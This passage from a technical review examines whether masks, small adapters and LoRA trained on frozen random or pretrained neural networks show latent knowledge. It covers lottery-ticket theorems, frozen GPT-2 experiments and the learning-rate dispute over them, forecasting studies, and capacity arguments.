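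Shen and colleagues' headline figures are higher, at 98% and 92%, but those networks were not fully random. Their embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the input and output) came from transformers already trained to translate. The random layer was also twice the standard width, while the trained models in the comparison kept the standard width. Citing 98% as the score of a random base therefore includes knowledge that came from training.

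At the standard width, using trained embeddings instead of random ones raised the best score from 29.45 to 30.95 on the small dataset and from 17.29 to 20.35 on the large one. These gains approximate the pretraining advantage for the embeddings alone. The comparison isn't exact because Shen and colleagues masked the random embeddings but left the trained ones whole.

On two language-understanding tasks, again with pretrained embeddings, the masked network reached 79% of a trained model's accuracy at recognizing duplicate questions and 91% at judging whether one sentence follows from another. These percentages don't show how far the network is above chance. A coin flip would already get at least half of the trained model's accuracy on the duplicate-question task, so the 79% is less impressive than it looks.

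This transformer reuses one set of random weights across several layers, so any difference in how those layers behave must come from the masks. Giving each layer its own random weights did not significantly change the scores on the small dataset.

### Subset sums

One explanation for why a collection of random weights can contain a good network is that a large enough collection contains almost anything. Ramanujan and colleagues argue that each subnetwork of an infinitely wide network has a tiny chance of resembling a good one, but the number of subnetworks grows so fast with width that one of them almost certainly does. Williams and colleagues relied on a similar chance match in their theorem about biases, and their bound required trillions of units for a toy network.

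Masks need far fewer weights because the weights they keep are summed. Suppose a trained network has a connection with weight 0.35, and four random weights could replace it: −0.8, 0.45, 0.3 and −0.1. The closest single weight is 0.3, which is off by 0.05, but keeping both 0.45 and −0.1 gives exactly 0.35.

Four weights have 2⁴ = 16 subsets, and here all 16 have different sums, ranging from −0.9 to 0.75. Each extra weight doubles the number of subsets. Finding a subset with a given total is the subset-sum problem from computer science.

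To use this in a network, the construction replaces the single connection with a small random layer. The input x goes to several hidden units, whose outputs go to one receiving unit. Without a nonlinearity, each path would multiply x by the product of its two random weights, and the receiving unit would add up the paths that the mask keeps. These products take the place of the four numbers above. ReLU blocks negative values, so the construction needs one group of paths for positive inputs and another for negative inputs. Each layer of the target becomes two random layers, so the random network in these theorems is usually twice as deep as the target.

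*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof that masking is enough. It showed that for any ReLU network with bounded weights, a random network of twice the depth and sufficient width contains, with high probability, a subnetwork that approximates it. This result is known as the strong lottery ticket theorem, "strong" because the subnetwork needs no training.

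The proof approximates each target value with a single random path rather than a sum of many weights, so getting within an error ε requires a number of candidates proportional to 1/ε. For a target network of width d and depth l, the required width grows roughly as d⁵l²/ε².

Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, replaced the search for one close path with subset sums. A theorem by George Lueker says that a number of random values proportional to log(1/ε) is enough for some subset to land within ε of any target in a fixed range. Halving the error then takes a few more values instead of twice as many. The required width becomes proportional to

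d · log(dl / min(ε, δ))

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. For a target of width 100 and depth 2, with ε and δ both 0.01, and leaving out the constants, the earlier bound gives a width of about 400 trillion and the new one about 1,000. With high probability, the same random network works for every target of that size, with a different mask for each.

Pensia and colleagues also tried the construction on a real network. They trained a two-layer network with 500 hidden units to 97.19% accuracy on MNIST and approximated each of its 397,000 weights by choosing from about 21 random numbers. The approximate network had the same accuracy. Solving the subset-sum problems took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores.

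Pensia and colleagues first trained a network, then expressed its weights as a list of which random numbers to add. The theorem guarantees that such a list exists for any target, even one that computes something useless, so its existence is not evidence that the random numbers contained knowledge of handwritten digits.

The theorems apply to masks over individual weights. Malach and colleagues show that deleting whole units in a network with one hidden layer is no more powerful than training only its output layer. Neither method can efficiently approximate even a single ReLU unit, whereas a weight mask can. This fits the results for image networks, where random ResNets fell much further short of full training's performance when BatchNorm scales switched off entire features than when masks removed individual weights.

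### Attention

These early theorems do not cover transformers because they do not account for attention, the operation that combines information from different positions in a text. Attention compares two positions by multiplying one position's vector by a query matrix and the other's by a key matrix, then taking the inner product of the results. A single masked random matrix cannot in general approximate an arbitrary query matrix, so approximating the query and key matrices separately fails.

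Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, treat the query and key matrices together because only their product affects how attention compares tokens. The two random matrices already form the two layers that the subset-sum argument needs, so attention requires no extra depth. For inputs of dimension d, H attention heads (parallel copies of the operation) and approximation error ε, the theorem requires the inner dimension of each random head to grow as d · log(Hd³ᐟ²/ε). They extend the result to whole transformers, but only without the normalization layers that real language models have.

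In a small synthetic task, the error of their masked attention fell as 0.8e^(−0.06n), where n is the inner dimension. About 12 more dimensions halved the error, consistent with the predicted logarithmic relationship between dimension and error. They also ran edge-popup on randomly initialized GPT-2 models with Wikipedia text. Making the query and key weights about 2.8 times larger, as their theory suggests, lowered the loss and brought it closer to that of trained models. Scaling the weights much further raised the loss.

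### Finding a good mask

A theorem that a good mask exists gives no efficient way to find it. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can find the best mask for every dataset. Edge-popup works well in many cases, though it isn't guaranteed to find the best mask. Pensia and colleagues used edge-popup on random networks with about the same number of weights but different layouts, and accuracy depended on the layout.

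Accuracy also depends on tuning. Zhou and colleagues used learning rates between 20 and 100, which are far too high for ordinary training. When Ramanujan and colleagues reran that method for comparison, they raised the learning rate to 200 and changed the weight distribution, and its accuracy improved significantly.

Researchers are still improving the search for good subnetworks. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) criticizes edge-popup for keeping the same fraction of weights in each layer and for its straight-through gradients, which can bias and slow the search. *Double-Scoring* (2026) calls the existence of strong lottery tickets "no longer in doubt" and treats finding them as the open problem. It proposes a method that uses about as much compute as ordinary training. Until search methods are more reliable, a masked random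 network may score low only because the search missed a good subnetwork.

### How much a mask can hold

A supermask is learned, even though descriptions of supermasks often stress, correctly, that no weight was ever trained. A mask over a million weights can hold up to a million bits, or 125,000 bytes, about 4,800 times as much as Morris and colleagues' 26-byte adapter.

If the fraction of weights to keep is fixed in advance, the mask holds somewhat less. For N weights and a fraction q kept, the number of bits is approximately

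N · [−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)]

In a network with a million weights, a mask that keeps half of them can encode almost exactly 1,000,000 bits. Keeping 30% allows about 881,000 bits and keeping 10% allows about 469,000, so a mask can hold a lot of information even when it removes most of the weights.

The masks in these experiments are large enough to encode every training label. Zhou and colleagues trained on 55,000 MNIST digits, each in one of ten classes. Recording all the labels takes 55,000 × log₂ 10, or about 183,000 bits, while the mask for their 266,000-weight network can hold 266,000 bits. The margin is larger for ImageNet. The Wide ResNet-50 has 69 million weights, so a mask that keeps 30% of them can hold about 61 million bits, while the labels of all 1.3 million images take about 13 million.

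Capacity is an upper limit, and a trained mask may use only part of it. Many different masks make a network compute nearly the same function. The masks also did well on new images, so they were not simply storing labels. But an adapter of this size could have learned the task from the data, so its success cannot show that the base model already contained the skill.

Pensia and colleagues use the same kind of counting argument to prove that their bound is nearly the best possible. A mask over N random weights can produce at most 2ᴺ different networks. Approximating any d × d matrix to within ε requires roughly (1/ε) raised to the power d² different networks, so N must be at least about d² · log₂(1/ε). With ε = 0.01, the minimum is between six and seven random weights, and as many mask bits, per target weight. Using random weights doesn't reduce the number of bits needed here, because the mask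 has to contain all the information that specifies the target.

Zhou and colleagues note that a random seed and a mask are enough to rebuild the whole network. The seed is just a number that starts the random-number generator and is unrelated to the task, so anything specific to the task must be in the mask, apart from choices such as the architecture and the learning rate.

*Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) used one random network for many tasks, with a separate mask for each. One experiment had 2,500 tasks, each of which scrambled the pixels of the MNIST digits in a different fixed order. Another divided ImageNet into smaller classification tasks. The masked network averaged 89.6% accuracy on these, compared with an upper bound of 92.6% that took as much storage as 100 separate networks. The masks and the random network together took about 2% of that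 space. The random weights are very unlikely to have held knowledge of 2,500 arbitrary scrambles before the masks were trained.

Selecting random weights can also work without deleting connections. In *Slot Machines*, Aladago and Torresani (2021) gave each connection several fixed random values and trained scores to choose one of them, so every connection stayed active. With two values (one bit) per connection, a small network reached 97.0% on MNIST and a six-layer convolutional network reached 85.1% on CIFAR-10. With eight values (three bits), the MNIST score rose to 98.2%, and the six-layer network did better than the same network with weights trained in the usual way. Like masks, these methods use the training data to make a large number of choices.

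### Masks as an alternative to fine-tuning

Engineers also train masks on pretrained networks instead of fine-tuning the weights. A mask takes up much less storage than a fine-tuned copy, so many versions of a model can be kept in little space. Researchers have also used masks to test what a language model encodes. Piggyback (Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik, 2018) freezes a network pretrained on ImageNet and learns a mask for each new task. Wortsman and colleagues describe their method as an extension of Piggyback that uses random weights instead of pretrained ones.

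The results on random networks suggest that a mask can assemble a skill from weights that happen to be available. A mask that does well on a pretrained network may have done the same, though the natural interpretation is that the skill was already there and the mask removed whatever was in the way. Pretrained weights may well work better than random ones, but only a random-initialization control can measure how much better.

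The random-initialization control matters more for masks than for most small adapters because masks can store more information. The smaller version of BERT has about 110 million parameters, so a mask over all of them could hold up to 110 million bits. BitFit, which changes the biases, trains under 0.1% of the parameters, or at most 3.5 million bits at 32 bits per number. The mask therefore has more than 30 times the capacity of BitFit, even though it leaves every surviving weight unchanged.

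## Frozen transformers compared with random ones

A random-initialization control is reliable only if both the pretrained and the random model are trained well. The best-known example is a 2021 dispute over GPT-2. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze most of GPT-2 and adapted it to images, proteins and logic puzzles. They reported that it did better than a frozen random model and about as well as transformers with every weight trained. Four months later, a second team tuned the learning rates and found that the fully trained transformers did better than frozen GPT-2. Frozen GPT-2 still did better than the frozen random model, but the size of its advantage changed a good deal.

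### GPT-2 on images and proteins

Lu and colleagues froze GPT-2's attention and feedforward layers, which hold nearly all its weights. They trained a new input layer, a new output layer, the positional embeddings (vectors that mark each item's place in the sequence) and the scales and offsets of layer normalization. Layer normalization is like BatchNorm but computes its mean and standard deviation over the features at one position instead of over a batch. On CIFAR-10, the trained parts formed an adapter of about 107,000 parameters, or 0.086% of the network.

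The adapter could not have done these tasks alone. On CIFAR-10, the input layer processes one 4 × 4 patch of the image at a time, and the output layer receives only the result at the last position, so only the frozen attention layers can combine patches. With a zero base, the shortcut connections would carry each patch through separately, and the output layer would receive only the last patch.

The table gives test accuracy for the 12-layer GPT-2, with the pretraining advantage in the fourth column.

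| Task | Frozen pretrained | Frozen random | Advantage | Fully trained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit memory: restore a half-hidden bit string seen earlier | 100% | 75.8% | 24.2 | 100% |
| Bit XOR: mark where two 5-bit strings differ | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| ListOps: evaluate nested list operations | 38.4% | 34.3% | 4.1 | 38% |
| MNIST digits | 98.0% | 91.7% | 6.3 | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 in patches | 68.2% | 61.7% | 6.5 | 70.3% |
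| CIFAR-10 in grey, pixel by pixel | 38.6% | 36.1% | 2.5 | 42% |
| Protein folds, 1,195 classes | 12.7% | 9.3% | 3.4 | 9% |

The figures in the last column come from different models. Lu and colleagues had trouble training all 12 layers on small datasets, so the CIFAR-10 figure comes from a three-layer network. They took the ListOps, pixel and protein figures from other papers, which used smaller models. In their headline comparison, the frozen model's CIFAR-10 score of 72.1% comes from a 36-layer GPT-2.

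The random base did well on several tasks, but a high score does not always mean that the base contributed much. Lu and colleagues point out that its 91.7% on MNIST is about what a linear classifier gets from the raw pixels.

"Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines" also tests whether pretrained weights help only because of their scale. In this control, the random weights had the same mean and standard deviation, layer by layer, as GPT-2's trained weights. Compared with the ordinary random base, accuracy rose to 100% on bit memory, 97.2% on MNIST and 37.4% on ListOps, which removed most of the pretraining advantage on all three, but fell to 56.5% on CIFAR-10. Part of the advantage in the table therefore comes from the scale of the weights rather than from anything specific GPT-2 learned.

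The gap between pretrained and random transformers also depended on depth. When Lu and colleagues trained only the output layer and normalization on ListOps, a two-layer pretrained model scored 36% and a two-layer random one 16%. With six layers, the scores were 38% and 35%. A random base seems to need more layers to mix information from different positions, so a control on a shallow network could show a large advantage for pretraining that mostly disappears in a deeper one.

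### The learning-rate dispute

Lu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 for every transformer they trained, except on the protein task. Rothermel, Li and colleagues reran four of the tasks with rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (2021). They used the 12-layer GPT-2 for all four, chose the best rate for each version on separate validation data, and averaged three runs.

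| Task | Frozen random | Frozen pretrained | All trained, random start | All trained, pretrained start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 38.9% | 46.1% | 57.6% | 56.3% |
| MNIST | 98.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 in patches | 61.8% | 66.3% | 77.8% | 77.7% |
| CIFAR-10, pixel by pixel | 44.2% | 54.7% | 62.0% | 67.8% |

Rothermel and colleagues contradicted the claim that a frozen pretrained transformer matches a fully trained one. Training every weight from a random start did better on all four tasks, by 7 to 12 points on three of them. Their results did support the claim that a frozen pretrained transformer beats a frozen random one. It did so on all four tasks, and the random one never caught up within the training time they allowed.

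The original learning rate was just below the point where training the whole network breaks down. Lu and colleagues got 32.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they fine-tuned all of the pretrained GPT-2 at that rate, whereas a tuned rate gave 77.7%. Small adapters tolerate higher rates, so using a single high rate favoured the frozen networks. On the pixel task, any lower rate would have reversed the ranking, and on ListOps each rate tested between 0.00001 and 0.001 gave a different order for the four versions.

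The learning rate can't fully explain the original result, although Rothermel and colleagues call that result an artefact of it. Lu and colleagues copied the fully trained scores for ListOps and the pixel task from models whose settings had been tuned, though those models had only three layers. The ListOps software also had two bugs. It cut every expression off at 512 tokens, although some ran to 2,000, and it dropped the closing brackets, which made long expressions impossible to solve. Rothermel and colleagues fixed both bugs, so the ListOps scores in the two tables are not comparable.

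Tuning also changed the advantage of pretraining. On MNIST it shrank from 6.3 points to 0.5, because the random base improved to 98.0%. On the pixel task it grew from 2.5 points to 10.5, because the pretrained base gained twice as much as the random one. So an untuned experiment can exaggerate or hide the advantage of pretraining. Nobody retuned the bit memory experiment, which had the largest gap in the original results, at 24 points. Rothermel and colleagues left out the bit tasks because they said transformers had already solved them, but this was not true of the frozen random transformer.

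The surviving advantage is hard to read as latent knowledge of the tasks, because GPT-2 learned from text and had never processed an image patch. Lu and colleagues also pretrained a transformer only on the bit-memory task, then froze it and adapted it to MNIST. It reached 97.8%, almost the same as GPT-2's 98.0%, though random bit strings contain no information about handwriting. Pretraining can apparently improve general operations, such as matching and moving information between positions, that help with unrelated tasks. However, these scores come from the untuned experiments, and the tuned random base also reached 98.0% on MNIST without pretraining. *Better Together* (2025) found that language pretraining helped with images in BERT too. It loaded BERT's weights into an image classifier and got better ImageNet results than with random weights, whether the loaded layers were frozen or trained.

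### Training only the embeddings

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained only a transformer's input, output and positional embeddings and left all other parameters at their random initial values. Most of their networks had two layers.

The first experiments used four tasks. In modular addition, the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 199. In the needle-in-a-haystack task, it reads up to 30 marker-value pairs, then one of the markers again, and must return that marker's value. The other two tasks are adding two ten-digit numbers and judging whether a string of parentheses is balanced. A network's width is the number of entries in each of its internal vectors.

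| Task | Random, width 1,024 | Random, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Needle in a haystack | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Balanced parentheses | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% |

For modular addition, the wide network had about 204,000 trained parameters and 25 million frozen ones. It scored perfectly on sums it had not seen in training, so it had not simply memorized the answers. The parentheses task is weaker evidence, because a transformer with a plain running sum in place of attention scored 97.3% on it.

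Zhong and Andreas explain these results by what they call subspace selection. The vectors inside the wide network have 1,024 entries, but the trained embeddings can confine them to a few directions. The small function that the random layers then compute depends on those directions, and training searches for embeddings that lead to a useful one. Modular addition needs few dimensions. Zhong and Andreas show that a two-layer transformer can do it with vectors of at most six entries, using three copies of a method that places the numbers on a circle. The random network's trained embeddings formed circles, as they do in fully trained networks.

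The internal vectors partly support this account. On modular addition, the ten most important directions accounted for 64% of the variation after the first random layer, compared with 22% in a fully trained network. The ten most variable single units accounted for only about 3%. Unlike a supermask, embedding training therefore does not work by picking out a few units. On the needle task, however, variation was less concentrated in the random network than in the trained one (30% against 84%), though both solved the task.

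In a more direct test, Zhong and Andreas trained the embeddings of a large random transformer to reproduce the outputs of a smaller random target transformer. The error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 and then to 32. This fits the idea that embedding training can find small computations in a random network but not large ones.

Two further tasks require more capacity. In the first, the network had to memorize an arbitrary number for each of 262,144 pairs. A fully trained network got 80.5% of them right, while a random network of the same width got 4.5%. The random network had fewer trained parameters and also stored less in each, 0.41 bits compared with 2.88.

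The second was language modelling on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The random transformer reached a loss of 2.64 and the fully trained one 1.35. These losses are equivalent to choosing the next token from about 14 equally likely options for the random transformer and about 4 for the trained one. The random transformer had about 10 million trained parameters, yet it did no better than a fully trained one with 0.7 million, and adding more random layers did not help. The random transformer's stories were mostly grammatical and stayed with the same character, but they made little sense.

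Finding these circles in an adapted pretrained transformer would not show that pretraining taught it to add, since the random network formed them too. Zhong and Andreas describe such abilities as already present in the random network, which is true in the sense that suitable embeddings exist, but those embeddings were learned from tens of thousands of solved sums. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make a fully random transformer reproduce a kernel estimator, a standard statistical method that predicts by averaging the outcomes of similar examples.

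### Forecasting without the language model

From 2023, researchers built systems around language models to forecast numerical series such as electricity use, traffic and weather. They hoped that a model trained on sequences of words would also be good at sequences of numbers. *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (Tan, Merrill and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these systems. OneFitsAll freezes the same parts of GPT-2 as the 2021 experiments did and trains nearly the same adapter. Time-LLM freezes all of LLaMA, and CALF adds LoRA to GPT-2.

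Tan and colleagues made three simpler versions of each system. One removed the language model, and the other two replaced it with a single attention layer or a single transformer block, trained from random initialization. Across 13 datasets and two measures of error, at least one simpler version beat Time-LLM in all 26 cases, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19. These counts somewhat favor the simpler versions, which had three chances to win each case. Removing the language model from Time-LLM without replacing it lowered the mean absolute error on 8 of the 13 datasets. On the weather data, Time-LLM took 3,003 minutes to train, while the simpler versions took about two.

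Removing a language model shows whether the system needs it, but not whether pretraining helped. Tan and colleagues also tested a version of CALF in which they randomized GPT-2's weights and then trained all of them. This version had the lowest error in 8 of 16 cases, compared with 3 for the original CALF and 5 for a version with a frozen pretrained GPT-2 and no LoRA. They conclude that knowledge from text helps very little.

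That comparison trains the whole network on one side and only an adapter on the other, so it is not a random-initialization control. The paper's results do include a proper control, which freezes both the pretrained and the randomly initialized GPT-2 and trains only the parts around them. The pretrained base had lower error in 14 of 16 cases, but never by more than about 3%. Pretraining helped in this setting, but too little to matter much in practice.

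Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026) reply most directly in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, arguing that earlier tests used too little data and too few of the language model's layers. They trained on 55 datasets together, kept all of GPT-2's layers, and tested on ten of these datasets and seven new ones. With GPT-2 frozen, pretrained weights beat random ones on all 17.

But the system with no language model also beat the one with a frozen random GPT-2 on all 17 datasets, so part of the pretrained model's lead over the random one came from the damage that random layers did to the signal. The pretrained GPT-2 beat the system with no language model on 12 of the 17, a less impressive but more relevant result. When Qiu and colleagues trained all the weights, starting from pretrained weights worked better than starting from random ones on 12 datasets and worse on the other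 5.

Other studies disagree about whether pretraining helps when all the weights can change. In *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*, Riachi, Rasul and colleagues (2025) trained the language model T5 on time series. Its error stopped falling early when training began from random weights, but kept falling when it began from language-pretrained weights. *From Tokenizer Bias to Backbone Capability* (2025) found no significant advantage in starting from a language model's weights, and estimated that training on about 50 million time-series samples is enough to match a frozen GPT-2. The way the system connects numbers to the language model may explain some of the disagreement, because an adapter that makes little use of the pretrained weights will show little advantage from them. When *Context-Alignment* (2025) replaced a growing share of GPT-2's weights with random ones, the error of its own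 method rose to the level of OneFitsAll's.

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. It also warns that removing a language model while changing the preprocessing or the tuning budget does not measure what pretraining contributes, because it tests a different system.

### Which tasks a random base can carry

A frozen random transformer can be adapted to perform a task, such as bit XOR or modular addition, when the rule is compact and the network is wide enough to contain it. The same adapter method solved modular addition at width 1,024 but was close to guessing at width 16, although a fully trained network of width 16 solved it. A control on a small network may therefore fail on a task that a larger random network would do perfectly. Since current language models are far wider than 1,024, adapter success on short algorithmic tasks is weak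 evidence that their pretraining supplied the skill.

Tasks that depend on many separate facts are much harder with a random base, because the adapter has to store all the facts itself. The memorization experiment suggests that spare capacity in the adapter isn't enough. The answers contained about 2.4 million bits, and the trained embeddings could store 8.4 million at 32 bits per number, but the network recovered only about 107,000. Ordinary language combines grammar, which the random transformer partly learned, with many facts about words. Pretraining should therefore give a large advantage on such a task, and that advantage is some evidence that the frozen weights hold information the adapter could not have stored.

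Forecasting is different because the trained layers around the base can account for most of the performance. A model with a random base may therefore score well even if the base contributes nothing or makes the result worse. The control needs a second test with the base removed.

These distinctions are only a rough guide to a new task. In *Prior-Fitted and Frozen Scorers for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a frozen random transformer scored how well different kinds of data, such as medical images and test results, belonged together. It was competitive with well-tuned trained models on three datasets but did poorly on a fourth, even though the task was the same on all four.

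## Low-rank adapters on random weights

When all base weights are zero, training scales, biases or masks cannot make the output depend on the input, but LoRA can, because its added term BA is itself a low-rank weight matrix. A high score on a random base can therefore mean that the adapter used the random features, or that the BA terms acted as a small network alongside them.

### How high the rank must be

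Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, worked out a rank at which LoRA can turn one network into another. Their main theorem is about fully connected ReLU networks in which every layer has width D. Suppose the frozen network has L layers, the target has T, and M = L/T (rounded down) is the number of frozen layers available for each target layer. If both networks have random weights from continuous distributions, then with probability 1 it is enough to have rank

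R ≥ D/M

Some choice of adapters and biases then makes the frozen network's output match the target's exactly on a bounded set of inputs.

For example, if a frozen network has 20 layers of width 1,000 and the target has two layers of the same width, each target layer gets M = 10 frozen layers, so rank 100 is enough. Each adapter then has 2 × 100 × 1,000 = 200,000 parameters, so the 20 adapters have 4 million in total, compared with the target's 2 million weights. A deeper frozen network would allow a lower rank but need more adapters, so the total would stay at about twice the target's size. As with the theorem about normalization scales, the adapters have enough parameters to specify the target completely. At rank 8, a common choice in practice, a random network of width 4,096 would need 512 layers to copy a single target layer.

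The proof works because the ranks of adapters in successive layers add up. Ignoring ReLU, two adapted layers compute

(W₂ + Δ₂)(W₁ + Δ₁) = W₂W₁ + W₂Δ₁ + Δ₂(W₁ + Δ₁)

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the adapters. The last two terms each have rank at most R, so together they can change the product W₂W₁ by a matrix of rank up to 2R. With M layers the limit is MR. The change needed to turn a random product into a random target matrix has full rank D, so MR must reach D. Large biases take care of ReLU, as in the theorem about scales.

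A pretrained base may need a smaller change than a random one to match the target. In the general version of the theorem, the required adapter rank is the rank of that change divided by M, the number of frozen layers per target layer. With width 16 and M = 2, a random base needs rank 8, but a base that differs from the target by a matrix of rank 4 needs only rank 2. The theory therefore predicts that the advantage of pretraining will be largest at low rank and will vanish once the adapter is large enough to turn either base into the target.

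Zeng and Lee saw this pattern in networks of width 16. Error on the random base was close to zero at rank 8 and above, and pretraining on the target task lowered the rank needed. A rank-8 adapter for a 16 × 16 matrix has 256 numbers, as many as the matrix. For multi-layer networks, ordinary training at low ranks found better adapters than the ones in the proof, so the theorem's rank is sufficient but not always necessary.

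Zeng and Lee also compared LoRA with training the last layers. If the first layer of a random network stays frozen, training the later layers cannot make the network exactly equal to even a one-layer target. For transformers without shortcut connections, LoRA with a rank of half the embedding size can turn one network into any other of the same size. For embeddings of 4,096 numbers, that rank is 2,048, and the adapter again has as many parameters as the matrix it modifies. All of these results are about which adapters exist, and Zeng and Lee leave open whether training finds them and whether they work on new data.

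### Digits with and without a base

In their 2026 preprint, Hazan and colleagues trained LoRA on random networks of many kinds. Each adapted layer computes

h_out = β W_seed h_in + (α/r) BA h_in

Here h_in and h_out are the layer's input and output, and W_seed is a frozen random matrix that a program can regenerate from its seed. Each layer has one trained scale, β, which starts at 1. Training could in principle remove the random base by setting β to 0. The method also trains the output layer and, in language models, the token embeddings.

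On MNIST, a random network with four hidden layers reached 89.3% accuracy at rank 1, 96.8% at rank 8 and 97.8% at rank 32, compared with 98.4% under full training. The rank-8 version trained 21,774 parameters, under 4% of the number in the full network. Average accuracy at rank 8 varied by about 0.2 points across 22 distributions for the random weights, including one with only two values.

Random weights may be so interchangeable here because the network hardly depends on them. Hazan and colleagues also trained the adapters with the base weights set to zero, and in a third test they trained them on a random base and then removed it.

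| Rank | Random base | Zero base | Random base, removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.1–89.3% | 82.9% | 82.6% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 91.0% | 90.8% |
| 4 | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.4% |
| 8 | 96.3% | 96.3% | 96.3% |

The random-base figures for ranks 2 to 8 are averages over the 22 distributions and three network sizes. The rank-1 figure is a range from a separate set of runs.

From rank 2 upwards, the random weights made no measurable difference. At rank 1 they may have added a few points, but the zero-base scores at that rank had a standard deviation of 4.9 points. Hazan and colleagues treat any score above 85% as evidence of nonlinear learning because they put a linear classifier's score at about that level. Lu and colleagues put it near 92%, and by that figure ranks 1 and 2 do no better than a linear classifier.

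Given the zero-base result, if rank-8 LoRA brought a pretrained network of this kind to 96% on MNIST, that would not be evidence that the network had latent knowledge about digits.

### Whether the adapter uses the random weights

Hazan and colleagues nevertheless argue that training "actively exploits" the random base, mainly because β stayed positive in every architecture. Its median was about 0.91 in the language models and 0.99 in a vision transformer. But β started at 1, so a final value near 1 may only mean that changing it would have done little to reduce the loss. Removing the base after training tests the claim more directly, and on MNIST this did not hurt performance.

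Another result in the same paper is hard to reconcile with this one, because it suggests that the adapter does depend on its random base. In a robustness check that varied the base's seed, the smallest MNIST network at rank 8 averaged 60%, far below its normal 95% to 96%. An adapter that ignored its base should have worked about as well with a new one. Replacing the base does add unfamiliar noise, which removing it does not, but if the original random signal was too weak to matter, the new one should have been too.

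An adapter can learn to use a random base when the task requires it. Hazan and colleagues divided nine of the digits into three groups, gave each group its own random base, and trained one shared adapter on all three. With the matching base, the network classified 97% to 99% of a group's digits correctly, and it assigned other digits to that group's classes. The adapter had to respond to the base because only the base indicated which group's classes to use, a signal it doesn't carry in ordinary training.

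They also tested a resampled base, in which the random weights change while the adapter trains.

| When the random weights change | Rank 2 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 92.6% | 95.5% | 96.8% |
| Once per pass through the data | 68.0% | 89.0% | 95.5% |
| Two sets of weights per training step | 42.5% | 54.9% | 91.2% |
| Four sets within each batch | 41.5% | 47.7% | 56.3% |

Hazan and colleagues conclude that a fixed base is necessary. They argue that a low-rank adapter relies on the base as a stable reference, while a high-rank adapter has enough capacity to learn the task without it. The zero-base scores do not support the claim about low-rank adapters. At rank 2, an adapter with no base gets 91.0%, so the drop to 42% must come almost entirely from interference by the changing weights rather than the loss of useful features. Setting β to zero would have removed this interference.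 Training pushed β towards zero at high rank under frequent resampling, but the low-rank networks evidently failed to suppress the base.

Better evidence that random weights help at low rank comes from a Decision Transformer, a network that learned to control a simulated running robot from recordings of an expert. Under resampling, its β values fell below 0.001, so the trained network effectively had a zero base. At rank 1, the resampled network scored 4% on a scale where 100% is expert performance, while an adapter on a fixed random base scored 61%. At rank 8, the resampled network scored 91.0% and the fixed-base one 91.8%, close to the 91.9% of a fully trained network. The fixed random weights seem to have provided something that a rank-8 adapter could learn without them but a rank-1 adapter could not. The rank-1 result is noisy, with a standard deviation of 21 points on the fixed base,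 and noise from resampling may also have harmed the resampled adapter early in training. Using a zero base from the start would give a cleaner comparison.

### Images, graphs and hospital records

The table gives results on four harder tasks, all with random bases. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | Rank | LoRA on random base | Full training | Parameters trained |
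|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20-layer convolutional network | 16 | 87.7% | 90.8% | 38.3% |
| Which molecules inhibit HIV (AUROC) | 16 | 0.756 | 0.776 | 10.9% |
| Subject of a research paper, 40 classes | 32 | 70.1% | 71.9% | 35.6% |
| Death in intensive care (AUROC) | 1 | 0.832 | 0.836 | 3.7% |

The two middle tasks use graph networks, which pass information along the bonds between atoms or the citations between papers. Hazan and colleagues summarize their results as recovering 96% to 100% of full performance, but these percentages include the score that guessing would get. On the HIV task, the adapter recovered 97.5% of the full AUROC but only 93% of the part above chance.

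Two of the adapters trained more than a third as many parameters as the full network, which is large for restricted fine-tuning. Smaller adapters did much worse, with rank-1 accuracy of 61.1% on CIFAR-10 and 57.5% on the research papers. The form of the adapter also mattered. DoRA, a LoRA variant that handles the size and direction of the weights separately, raised rank-1 accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 76.7% when combined with shortcut connections.

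These results show that adapters can do well on a random base, but not how much the random features contributed. Measuring that would require a zero base for each task. For the intensive-care task, Hazan and colleagues also fully trained smaller versions of the network. One with only 2,210 parameters reached an AUROC of 0.831. The rank-1 adapter on the large random network had 3,482 trained parameters and reached 0.832, so its performance can be explained without any contribution from the random base.

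The smaller networks also complicate the preprint's broader claim that the lowest sufficient rank measures a task's complexity. Shrinking the random network to 2,210 parameters raised the rank needed from 1 to 4, although the patients and the prediction task were the same. Hazan and colleagues accept that the measure depends on network size.

### Language modelling

The largest experiment trained language models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The adapters had rank 8 and modified only the attention matrices. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct next token, so a lower loss is better.

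| Model | Total parameters | Full training | LoRA on random base | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3M | 2.4 million | 5.007 | 5.639 | 0.63 |
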